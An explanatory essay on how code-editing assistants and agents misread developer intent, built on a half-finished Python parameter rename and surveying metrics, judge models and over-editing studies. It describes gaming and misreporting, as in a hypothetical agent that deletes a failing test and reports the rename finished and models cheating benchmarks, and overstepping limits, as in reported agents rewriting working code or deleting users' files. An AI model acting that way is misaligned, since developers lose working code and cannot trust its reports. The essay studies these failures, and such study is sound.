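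Mozannar and colleagues demonstrated the bias towards short suggestions in an experiment. They trained a model on Copilot records to predict acceptance, then used it to rank the possible beginnings of correct solutions to 164 programming problems, from the first token up to the complete solution. When the prompt already included some of the solution, the top-ranked beginning covered no more than a fifth of the remaining code for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, which is unlikely to be wrong but saves almost no typing.

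Rewarding longer suggestions can also lead to padding. During reinforcement learning, an early version of GitHub's model added too many comments to its completions, so the team penalized unnecessary ones.

Zed is testing a measure called *kept rate*, which compares the text right after a prediction with the same region once editing there has stopped, and counts how many characters remain. Zed calls the later version "settled" and records it after ten seconds without edits to the region. Kunkle describes this ten-second rule as rough. It doesn't depend on whether the developer has committed the code, and Zed doesn't record the region until the developer stops editing it for ten seconds.

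Kept rate should be informative for ordinary completions, since Liang and colleagues found that developers mostly keep a completion nearly whole or remove it entirely. Deletions are harder to measure this way. After the wrong deletion, `fetch` contains 86 characters. If the developer then types `deadline` in all four places, those 86 characters are still there, so a simple count of surviving characters gives the deletion 100%. It would also give 100% if the developer undid the deletion, because undoing it only puts text back. If the assistant had instead suggested renaming the parameter but got only the name wrong, using `limit`, and the developer changed that to `deadline`, the suggestion would score lower than the wrong deletion, at about 82%, counting none of `limit` as kept.

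To detect an unwanted deletion, the measure would also have to check whether new text appears where the old text was. Checking only whether `timeout` returns would miss this one, because the developer replaces it with `deadline`.

Ten seconds can also be too short. If a developer accepts the deletion and then spends fifteen seconds looking up how another function names its time limit, the settled version will lack the parameter. Waiting longer would catch more of these cases, but it would also give the code more time to change for unrelated reasons, such as a change of mind or, as Kunkle mentions, an agent rewriting the whole region.

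Zed wants to use settled code to choose training examples, so it needs to filter out this noise. One idea was to generate ten predictions from the teacher model for each example and see whether any came close to the settled code. For 100,000 examples, that would take a million requests to a large model, which Kunkle considers too expensive. Zed can instead run its own small model about 50 times per example at almost no cost. The most useful examples are those where the best prediction is close to the settled code but not almost identical to it. If every prediction is far from the settled code, the developer probably changed direction, and if one is almost identical, the edit was probably obvious and the model would learn little from it.

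Even then, Zed generally trains on the prediction closest to the settled code, not on the settled code itself. This excludes edits that nobody could have predicted, but it could preserve a misreading that the model makes consistently. Suppose all 50 attempts at `fetch` delete the parameter. By the earlier calculation, the deletion is about 70% similar to the finished rename. Depending on its similarity cutoff, Zed would either discard the example as noise or count the deletion as a near miss and train on it.

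The share of code that people keep can also change while the assistant stays the same. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) studied people using Amazon's coding assistant on three tasks in a row. The final files contained 39% of the code lines the assistant suggested in the first task, 58% in the second and 66% in the third. The study suggests that participants became more confident in the tool, though the tasks also differed.

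### Are real users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Despite these problems, real use may still penalise bad suggestions more reliably than an artificial test. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make this argument about Composer, Cursor's model for agents, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a simulated task, a model that finds a way to cheat gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving", so their reactions can expose the cheating. The post states that this depends on the reward capturing what users want.

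When a suggestion would undo what the developer just typed, whether they accept it often shows whether they wanted it. A developer who has just typed a word can see that the suggestion would delete it, and will probably refuse. A benchmark made from finished commits can't penalise this mistake. Zed's experience also supports testing on real users, since Kunkle reports that offline scores don't necessarily match what people want in their editor.

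Users can penalise only the mistakes they notice, and a reward based on whether they accept a suggestion misses any they notice later. Hundreds of millions of requests can average out random slips, but if developers regularly accept a certain kind of wrong edit, more data will only strengthen the model's prediction that they want it.

A test can catch such errors if the developer's intent is known beforehand. Hutchison and colleagues' planted lines make this possible because the researchers know in advance that accepting the line would be a mistake. A company could run a similar trial with half-finished renames and measure how often developers accept the deletion. It would need volunteers and code that nobody depends on, since the trial works only if some people accept the wrong edit without noticing.

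## Why do automatic checks approve the wrong edit?

As well as relying on developers to catch bad edits, companies check edits automatically, mostly when preparing training data and comparing models. Most of these checks would pass the deletion of `timeout` because they don't measure whether the developer wanted to delete it.

### Syntax and error counts

The deletion easily passes a syntax check. `def fetch(url, ):` was already valid Python, and the shortened function is valid too.

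The editor's error messages carry more information. Once the developer deletes the name from the top line, a typical Python checker reports three undefined names, one for each remaining use of `timeout`. Kunkle describes a measure Zed is trying out, which counts the errors before a prediction and again after it. For `fetch`, the result depends on whether `connect`, `send_request` and `read` have default time limits:

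| Version of `fetch` | Errors if the calls have defaults | Errors if they require a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half-finished rename | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong deletion | 0 | 3 |
| Finished rename | 0 | 0 |

If the parameters have default values, wrongly deleting the arguments leaves as few errors as finishing the rename, and fewer than making no suggestion. If they have no defaults, the deletion replaces three undefined-name errors with three missing-argument errors, so the error count stays the same.

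Calls elsewhere in the program may not help a check reject the deletion. A call such as `fetch(url, 5)` is an error after the deletion because the function takes only one argument, but it was already an error before the deletion because the half-finished function also takes only one. Finishing the rename would remove this error. The deletion leaves it in place but doesn't add another, so a check that rejects edits only when they add errors would accept the deletion.

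### What the tests cover

Existing tests have a better chance of catching the mistake. Before the rename, `fetch` required a time limit, so any passing test that called it must have supplied one:

| How the test uses `fetch` | Wrong deletion | Correct rename |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch(url, 5)` | Fails | Passes |
| `fetch(url, timeout=5)` | Fails | Fails |
| Never calls it | Passes | Passes |

Only the first kind of test can distinguish between the two edits. The second fails with either edit because the function no longer has a parameter called `timeout`, so the developer will have to update the test as part of the rename. The third is common in code that uses a network, where programmers often replace a function like `fetch` with a stand-in during testing.

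Most test suites are also too slow to check a next edit suggestion, which has to appear within a fraction of a second. While the rename is half finished, the tests that call `fetch` fail whether or not the editor suggests anything.

Even a full test run covers only the requirements that someone thought to test. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured how often code passes its stated test but breaks a requirement that the request left out. They took 49 small Python problems from HumanEval+, an extended version of the HumanEval exercises, and removed some requirements from each description. For each problem, one test checked the requirements that remained, and up to three hidden tests checked the ones they had removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 then wrote five solutions to each problem from the shortened descriptions.

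| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Passing solutions that broke a hidden requirement | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| Margin of error for that rate (95%) | 40.4% to 68.1% | 50.0% to 76.5% |
| Problems with at least one passing solution | 47 | 46 |

The violation rate is an average across problems, so each problem counts equally no matter how many of its five solutions passed. The margins of error overlap too much to show that either model was better.

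In one problem, the full description asked for the unique values in a list, sorted in ascending order, but the shortened description left out the sorting. The stated test used the list `[-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]`, which is already in order, so a function that ignored order would pass. The hidden test used `[-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3]`, and every solution that had passed the stated test failed it.

For 45 of Claude's 47 problems and 42 of GPT-4.1's 46, either every passing solution met the hidden requirements or none did. Generating several solutions and checking whether they agree would reveal few of these violations, because the solutions usually break the same requirement.

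Whether a model met a requirement also depended on the usual way of solving the problem. Another problem, which asked for the prime factors of a number, had the same hidden rule about ascending order. All ten solutions followed the rule because the standard method finds the smallest factors first.

Some hidden requirements were impossible to guess. One function had to swap upper-case and lower-case letters, but reverse the whole text if it contained no letters. Nobody could infer the reversal rule from a request to swap case, or the word `deadline` from a deletion. The rates show how much a passing test leaves unchecked, but they aren't a good measure of how well models infer intent.

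The sample is also small, and one person decided what each imaginary developer wanted. Claude helped draft some of the hidden tests, which Haing and colleagues think may have lowered its measured rate. More importantly for next edit suggestions, the models wrote new functions and had no edit history to help or mislead them.

### Why a reversal detector stays silent

Zed built a check specifically for reversals, the fault that its model had learned from its teacher. The check calculates a *reversal ratio*, the number of characters in a prediction that undo the developer's edit, divided by all the characters the prediction adds or removes. Kunkle, in *ep_cli*, refined the calculation so that adding letters to a half-typed word doesn't count as undoing it. These cases come from Kunkle's *Re-add reversal tracking tests (#54169)*:

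| Before the developer's edit | After it | Prediction | Characters that undo the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hello beautiful world` | `hello world` | `hello beautiful world` | 10 of 10 |
| `the quick brown fox` | `the slow brown fox` | `the fast brown fox` | 4 of 8 |
| Nothing | `epr` | `eprintln!()` | 0 of 8 |
| `foo` | Nothing | `bar` | 0 of 3 |

In the second case, the prediction removes the developer's word `slow`, which counts as undoing the edit, but adds `fast` instead of restoring `quick`.

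The wrong deletion in `fetch` removes 25 characters: three uses of `timeout`, two commas and the spaces after them. None of this puts back what the developer removed, so the ratio is 0 out of 25. Zed's code treats a prediction as a likely reversal only when the ratio is above 0.9. A correct rename would also score close to zero, so the ratio can't distinguish it from the wrong deletion.

Two other test cases involve an ambiguous edit, in which a developer has typed `i` directly in front of `from`, giving `ifrom`. A prediction that deletes the `i` has a ratio of 1, even if the letter was a slip. In a longer version of the line, a prediction that expands the `i` into `import` on its own line has a ratio of 0. The detector always favours continuing what the developer typed. That is a sensible default for new text, but after a deletion, the developer could continue either by removing more text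 or by replacing what's gone.

### Comparing the edit with reference answers

Another way to check a prediction is to compare it with an edit already thought to be good. Zed does this on 5,000 test examples, using a measure called deltaChrF to compare each prediction with the teacher's. The measure compares the changes the two edits make, so unchanged code can't raise the score as it could under Chen and colleagues' rule. It also penalises making a wrong change more than leaving out a right one.

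A simplified version, which counts words and commas, shows how the deletion might score. Suppose the reference is the finished rename. Starting from the half-finished function, it removes `timeout` three times and adds `deadline` four times, for seven changes in all. The wrong deletion makes five changes, removing `timeout` three times and a comma twice. Let *P* be the share of a prediction's changes that match the reference, and *R* the share of the reference's changes that the prediction includes. With Zed's weighting, the score is:

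```
score = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)
```

| Prediction | *P* | *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the parameter | 3/5 | 3/7 | 0.56 |
| Rename to `limit` | 3/7 | 3/7 | 0.43 |

The deletion scores higher than a rename with the wrong name, although the rename is much closer to what the developer wants. Both edits correctly remove `timeout` three times, but the rename also adds `limit` four times, and all four additions count against it. Zed's measure counts runs of up to six characters instead of whole words, so its exact scores would differ.

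Zed compares each prediction with three teacher answers, and Kunkle considers a prediction probably good if it is close to any of them. One bad teacher answer is therefore enough to make a bad prediction look good. If the teacher deletes the uses of `timeout` in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the three answers deletes them is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

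By manually reviewing the predictions that differed most from the references, the team would find cases where the small model misread the developer's intent but the teacher didn't. If both had deleted `timeout`, the example would have had one of the best scores, so nobody would have had a reason to look at it.

### Asking a judge about the edit

Zed's training code can also use a judge model to assess a prediction. In one version, the judge receives the edit history, the current file and the predicted edit. It must decide whether the prediction undoes changes the developer made on purpose, and rate how likely the developer is to accept it, from 1 (definitely reject) to 5 (definitely accept).

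Deleting `timeout` doesn't undo anything, so the judge should answer no to the first question. On the scale for the second, 4 means a reasonable next step and 5 an obvious continuation, and either could describe a locally coherent edit. A more cautious judge might choose 3, for an edit that is plausible but not clearly right. By default, the code sends a prediction for repair only if the judge gives it 1 or 2 or considers it a reversal, so this edit would go through unchanged even with a 3. When a judge's assessment is available, the code doesn't use the reversal ratio to decide whether to repair a prediction.

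The second question is also about acceptance rather than intent. In the earlier example, 12% of developers wanted the deletion, but about 30% accepted it. A judge that predicted acceptance perfectly would still count the mistaken acceptances in the edit's favour.

If the checks flag a prediction for repair, a model receives the original task, the prediction and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The model can write a new prediction, decide that no edit is needed, or keep the first prediction if the criticism was mistaken. This design is sensible because a false alarm doesn't force the model to replace a good edit. It would probably work for `fetch` too if the explanation mentioned that the developer might be renaming the parameter, but the earlier checks are unlikely to flag the deletion for repair.

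### When a deliberate deletion is only a first step

Zed's teacher and repair prompts include a rule that when the edit history and the surrounding code suggest different edits, the model should prioritize the latest edits because they best reflect the developer's current intent. The prompts also repeat the rule that the model must never assume a deletion was accidental.

These rules help prevent reversals, but they could make the wrong deletion in `fetch` more likely. This is an inference from their wording, and Zed hasn't published a test of it. The three remaining uses of `timeout` suggest that the function still needs a time limit, but the latest edit suggests that the developer is removing it. If the model gives priority to the latest edit, it may delete the remaining uses to complete the removal.

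The rule about accidental deletions is correct here, since the developer meant to delete the word. But a deletion can be deliberate without being the purpose of the change. A model that treats it as the purpose will keep the word deleted but fail to carry out the developer's intent.

But the same prompts also warn that the developer may be in the middle of a rewrite. They tell the model to reason about the programmer's apparent goals instead of applying patterns mechanically, and allow it to suggest nothing when it is unsure. Zed added the rule about recent edits in the same revision as a rule that an uncertain model should predict only the part it is confident about. A model that followed all these instructions might notice the comma after `url` and wait.

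The cautious instructions work only if the model detects its own uncertainty. If it has already interpreted the edit as removing the parameter, they don't apply. Zed could test which instructions matter more by running the teacher on a few hundred half-finished renames, with and without the rule about recent edits, and counting the deletions.

### Why a second model can make the same mistake

A judge that sees only what the proposing model saw can't determine that the next word will be `deadline`, but it can reject the deletion without the name. In the earlier calculation, a model that accounted for the comma would give removal a 12% chance, which should earn a 1 or a 2 on Zed's scale. A model that didn't account for the comma would give it 40%, close enough to the middle of the scale that the edit might get a 3 and pass.

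A judge can help even without extra information, provided that it doesn't overlook the same clues as the model proposing the edit. Suppose the proposing model wrongly deletes `timeout` in 30 out of 100 half-finished renames. If the judge also misreads 30% of cases, it would approve about nine of those deletions if its mistakes were independent of the proposing model's, but all 30 if it misread the same cases. In the versions of Zed's code that name the models, the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the usual repair model is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the teacher in April 2026. Such closely related models are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

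Recent experiments have tested judges on *patches*, finished sets of changes written by agents to resolve reported problems. This isn't the same as judging a half-finished edit, and the judge has a written request to work from, which should make its job easier. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, collected patches from 35 coding agents for 250 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that people have screened. Three judges saw only the issue and the patch, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results. These are the median rates across the 35 agents:

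| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Successful patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

The judges accepted failed patches more often when the agent that wrote them was more capable. On the same issues, they accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than those from the worse half. Li found the same pattern with a second group of agents. This is only an association, but it makes sense that a stronger model's mistakes would look more like correct work. If the pattern also holds for next edit suggestions, a judge that worked well on last year's model could miss more of the current model's mistakes.

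The same judges still ranked the 35 agents fairly accurately, which is useful for choosing a model but not for deciding whether to show a particular edit.

### Finding the defect and approving it anyway

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave judges more to work with. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites, and could read the whole project and run their own tests. All the patches had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. The researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering:

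| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Repeating a review probably wouldn't have helped much, since Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 patches that it reviewed twice at high effort.

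A second model from the same family caught few of the wrong patches that the first one missed. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the same patches (26 × 28 / 55). They both accepted 21, so a company that required approval from both would still have let those through. This overlap doesn't prove that the models reason alike, because some patches are harder to judge than others.

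Across all the settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 they described part of it. A judge could likewise correctly report that `fetch` no longer accepts a time limit, but approve the edit on the assumption that the developer wanted this.

The reviewers may have been right to approve some of these patches. The stricter tests come from the official fix, which can do more than the issue asked for. When another model checked the 55 wrong patches, it found that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 and didn't require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted only one of those six, so the 45% figure probably overstates how often Opus approved a patch that failed to do what the issue asked. Even with a written request, the researchers couldn't always say what counted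 as a correct change.

When Opus seemed to rely on its memory of the original fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in its other reviews. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may compare a patch with the fix it remembers instead of with the issue, although the patches in those memory-based reviews may also have been harder to review.

Judges can also overlook explicit requirements. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the most common reason judges wrongly approved a function, at 37%, was that they missed incorrect behaviour. In one example, the function lacked a check for empty values that the description explicitly required.

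### Making the judge stricter or better informed

Telling the judge to be more critical can make it reject good edits. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often wrongly concluded that correct code failed to meet its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. An editor with such a judge would hide many good suggestions, including the deletion when a developer really is removing `timeout`.

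A written list of requirements gives the judge something more definite to check. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a judge with such a list on 504 patches that had already passed tests for the bug they were meant to fix. The judge rejected 219 (43.5%) for reasons such as treating a symptom instead of the cause. Some of these rejections were wrong. The judge reported compilation errors in five patches that had compiled and passed the tests.

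For `fetch`, the list would need only one requirement, that the function must still take a time limit. A judge could then reject the deletion without knowing the new name. But the developer hasn't written that requirement down, and if nothing else in the editor reveals it, the assistant would have to ask the developer.

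## What changes when an agent edits files without showing each change?

When a developer asks an agent to "rename `timeout` to `deadline`", the request gives the new name and makes clear that the developer doesn't want a removal. A next edit model lacks this information. The agent can also search the project for every call to `fetch`, read the tests and run them. It would probably have little trouble with the half-finished rename that a next edit model gets wrong.

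In exchange, the developer gives up some control. Someone who accepts twenty suggestions one at a time sees each edit, if only briefly, and may notice a wrong one. An agent can make the same twenty edits without stopping for review, then show only the combined diff or a message that the work is done. If the agent has an independent 1% chance of misreading the developer's intent on each edit, the chance of at least one misreading in twenty edits is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

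That calculation treats the edits as independent, which they aren't. An agent that runs the tests can find and fix some of its own mistakes, which lowers the risk. But each edit becomes part of the code the agent reads next, so one early misreading can lead to several more.

### How a rename can turn into a removal

Suppose the program has an offline mode that uses saved pages instead of the network:

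```python
def fetch_cached(url, timeout):
    return cache[url]

get = fetch_cached if offline else fetch
page = get(url, timeout=5)
```

`fetch_cached` never uses `timeout`. It has the parameter only so that the program can call either function in the same way. The developer asks for `timeout` to become `deadline` throughout the project. The agent changes the name in `fetch` and in the call, then runs a checker, which reports an unused parameter in `fetch_cached`:

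| What the agent finds | What it does next |
|---|---|
| `fetch_cached` never uses `timeout` | Removes the parameter instead of renaming it |
| `get(url, deadline=5)` fails offline, because `fetch_cached` no longer accepts a time limit | Removes `deadline=5` from the call |
| `get(url)` fails online, because `fetch` requires a `deadline` | Makes `deadline` optional, with no limit by default |
| A test expects the program to give up on a slow page after five seconds, and it no longer does | Deletes the test as outdated |
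| The remaining tests pass, and a search for `timeout` finds nothing | Reports that the rename is finished |

The misreading is in the first row. This developer wanted a rename, though someone clearing out leftovers of the old name might have welcomed that removal. Each of the next three edits deals with a problem caused by the one before, so a reviewer who compared each edit only with the previous one would find nothing odd. EditFlow's filter works roughly that way and might well accept them all. `fetch` ends up with the requested `deadline` parameter, but the program no longer sets a time limit.

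Comparing each edit with the original request would work much better. A rename doesn't change how many parameters a function has or what the program does, so the first removal already conflicts with the request. An editor would have shown that removal on its own, next to the cursor, but in the agent's final diff it is one line among perhaps dozens of correct ones.

Agents recover more easily from clumsy edits than from edits that miss the developer's intent. Many agents edit by replacing one exact piece of text with another. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) lists three drawbacks of this method: the replacement fails if a single space differs, nothing checks the syntax beforehand, and a change to one function's parameter can affect unrelated code. When the researchers removed a command that edits code by its structure, accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but GPT-5-mini's costs rose by 38.7%. The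 agents usually still succeeded, but they needed more attempts. A failed replacement produces an error that identifies the failed edit. Removing a parameter because it looks unused produces an error somewhere else, and the quickest way to clear that error is to remove more code.

### How much agents change beyond the task

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), from Microsoft, is the largest measurement of over-editing by agents. It covers 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's command-line agent with 18 models, of which 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and the rest on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks. The researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

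On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the problem. Most of the extra edits were to tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer may welcome, and outside test files the ratio was only 1.09. On DeepSWE, though, where the tasks add whole features, 58% of the extra edits were code.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in a SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks that researchers checked further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on some nearby input.

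Human developers did no better than the agents by the same test, with about 14% of their code blocks unneeded. A second measure reversed the order and put the agents 4.5 percentage points behind. But under that measure, a block also counts as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's own patch, which is bound to favour developers. It is therefore unclear whether agents write more unneeded code than people do.

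The study includes only patches that passed the tests, so it can't show how often agents misread a task. Even among those patches, its method would miss wrong edits that depend on each other. SWE-bench restores the original tests before grading, so the test of the slow page would have ruled out the patch in the rename example. Without that test, the patch could pass. If the researchers then restored only the parameter in `fetch_cached`, the offline call would fail for lack of an argument, and if they restored only the argument, the call would fail because `fetch_cached` doesn't accept it. Provided that a test covers offline mode, the method would count both removals as needed, though the developer wanted neither. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that undoing blocks one at a time can mislead in such cases.

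Their data also show that unneeded code mostly doesn't build up gradually over a long run. Agents wrote 83% of it while making the fix and 11% while revising it. Only 4% came from exploring or debugging, so forgotten experiments are a minor cause. The researchers also cut runs short when the agent's own tests first passed. Of 3,031 such early patches, 97.3% still solved the task, but together they had only 2% fewer code blocks than the finished versions. Most over-editing seems to start with the agent's first idea of the fix, as the trouble does in the rename example.

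The agent's own tests are unlikely to correct a wrong first idea, because agents write most of them after the fix. They are often good tests, and caught 68.1% of the bugs that the researchers planted, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. But an agent that had removed the parameter from `fetch_cached` might add a test that calls it with only an address. That test would pass despite the mistake, and could fail if someone restored the parameter.

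The amount of unneeded code an agent leaves depends heavily on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Sonnet 5 solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench Verified (81.4% and 80.6%), but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (the correlation between success and the share of code that was needed was −0.59). A company that picks its agent by success rate alone could therefore end up with more unneeded code.

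Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a finished patch. In the first, each model had to justify every piece of its own diff and drop whatever it couldn't justify. In the second, a program undid each block and left it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still passed:

| Cleanup | Unneeded blocks found | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still solved the task |
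|---|---|---|---|
| The model reviews its own diff | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Undo whatever the tests don't need | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

The second method covered only 2,495 patches, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Neither method protects well against misreading. A model that misread the parameter as a leftover could easily justify removing it, and the program would keep the removal because undoing only that change makes a test fail.

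Telling an agent in advance to keep its changes minimal may not help much either. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which such instructions barely reduced the size of agents' patches.

### When the agent has conflicting instructions

Many projects have a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells agents how the code works and which conventions to follow. If nobody updates it, it can contradict the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested such conflicts on 40 projects with Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. When the file and the code disagreed, Claude Code followed the code in 7.5% of its choices and Codex CLI in 0.8%.

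In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI went further and rewrote working code to match the outdated file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from 9 existing files. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the outdated file called for plain text constants, so Codex CLI replaced `Column`, a set of named values, and the original tests could no longer import it. Claude Code never rewrote existing code.

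These edits matched something the developers had written, but not what the project now needed. Adding one sentence of guidance largely fixed this, raising the share of choices that followed the code to 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex CLI and stopping the rewrites altogether. Goel and colleagues report much weaker results for requests to keep changes small. The added sentence probably worked better because it settled a specific conflict, whereas "change as little as possible" leaves the agent to work out what the task requires.

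An edit by the developer can also conflict with the request. *SWE-Touch* (2026) simulated users who made changes that conflicted with the task while an agent was working. These changes overturned 15.9% of the results in cases that a model had otherwise solved in most of its attempts. In 63.3% of the runs the researchers audited, the user's conflicting behaviour was still in the code at the end. Some models handled these edits better. Kimi K2.6 revised or removed the user's edit in 80% of runs, and GPT 5.5 did so at a similar rate while reading less than a third as many files.

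The benchmark treats the original task as the user's intent, so an agent that keeps the user's edit fails. In real work, a developer who steps in halfway may have changed their mind, and removing their edit would be a reversal. The rule in Zed's prompts that recent edits best reflect current intent would help in that situation but hurt in the benchmark.

### Accurate descriptions of the wrong change

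A developer who doesn't want to read a long diff may rely on the agent's summary instead. These summaries are usually accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull request descriptions were consistently close in meaning to the changes they described. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits, but people were better at summarising a whole pull request.

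Both studies compare the description with the code and leave out the original request. In the rename example, the agent could write "Rename `timeout` to `deadline`, remove unused parameter, delete outdated test", and this would match the diff. The description would still help a reviewer who wondered why a rename required deleting a test. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* suggests pull requests with many deletions or a wide scope may deserve a closer look, though it says further work has to establish the link to defects.

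### Two deletions in autumn 2026

Two widely reported incidents look like extreme versions of the same problem, but the available evidence points to other causes.

In early November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and Baude's current syllabus. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Baude returned to a message explaining that Claude had found one wrong page reference, had failed to change the notes, and had accidentally deleted the other files. The message also asked whether he could restore them through Dropbox, and he recovered everything that way.

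The cause of the deletion isn't known. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that neither the model nor the way it accessed the files is public. The message calls the deletion an accident, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence. A badly written command or permissions broader than Baude intended could explain the deletion. A misread goal seems less likely, because hardly anyone who asked for new page numbers would want their current syllabus deleted.

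The other incident, from September, has a clearer explanation, but it depends on the developer's own account in a Reddit post that is no longer available. Nobody has independently confirmed the losses. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock options. It was supposed to work only on copies. The first ten repairs went well. The eleventh required it to rebuild a test copy of the project, known as the mirror.

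Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the real project. The script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes that the other 48,218 were live files. The agent then told the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

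Deleting the old mirror was a sensible step towards what the developer had asked for, but the agent mistakenly treated everything that appeared inside the mirror's folder as part of the copy. This was a false belief about the file system, which needs a different remedy from misunderstanding the developer's goal.

If the agent had asked, "Shall I delete the old mirror and leave the originals alone?", the developer would presumably have said yes, and the script would have done the same damage. Even a list of the files to be deleted could have looked fine, because a file reached through a junction appears under the mirror's own folder name. The script needed to check where each path really led, or at least to stop when it found more than seven times as many files as the copy contained. Write protection on the original folder would have worked even if the agent hadn't accounted for junctions.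 Claude Code's sandbox limits the files that its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that it doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows.

In the rename case, by contrast, restricting the agent's access wouldn't prevent the wrong removal, because the agent needs permission to edit `fetch_cached` and already has the correct file location. A short exchange about what to do with the unused parameter would prevent it.

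In both incidents, recovery depended on whether a copy existed somewhere the agent's commands hadn't reached. Baude's files had earlier versions on Dropbox. The developer in the other incident had used Git, the standard program for recording a project's history, but the history was stored in a folder inside the project, which the script also reached. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on another server, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

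A separate backup would also preserve the old version of `fetch_cached`, but someone has to know they need it. Baude and the developer both learned of their losses from the agent's message. But after the mistaken rename, the agent reports success, and the developer may not learn that the time limit is gone until a slow server makes the program hang.

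## When should an assistant ask, stay silent or use the editor's rename command?

An assistant that can't tell what the developer wants can ask, or show nothing and wait for more evidence, instead of guessing. Once it knows that the developer is renaming something, it can leave the changes to the editor's rename command, which can't delete the parameter.

| Response | Errors it prevents | What it costs |
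|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Wrong edits that the developer's next action would have ruled out | Help comes late or not at all |
| Ask | Wrong edits that more waiting wouldn't prevent | The developer's time and attention |
| Use the rename command | Deletions and missed uses during a rename | A mistaken rename reaches every use at once |

### Waiting for the next keystroke

Silence works well just after the developer deletes `timeout`, because their next action often reveals their intent without the assistant having to ask. In the earlier example, about 88 of every 100 developers who deleted the name were renaming the parameter and 12 were removing it. If the editor offers the deletion at once, it helps the 12 and is wrong for the 88. If it waits until the cursor moves into the function body, it makes the offer to about 7 of the 12 and only 4 of the 88.

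Suppose a correct deletion saves ten seconds, and checking and ignoring a wrong one takes two. Offering the deletion immediately saves 120 seconds across the hundred developers and wastes 176, even if nobody accepts it by mistake. Waiting for the cursor saves 70 seconds and wastes 8, but five developers who wanted the deletion don't get it. Those who are renaming lose very little, because the assistant can offer to change the other three uses once they have typed `deadline`.

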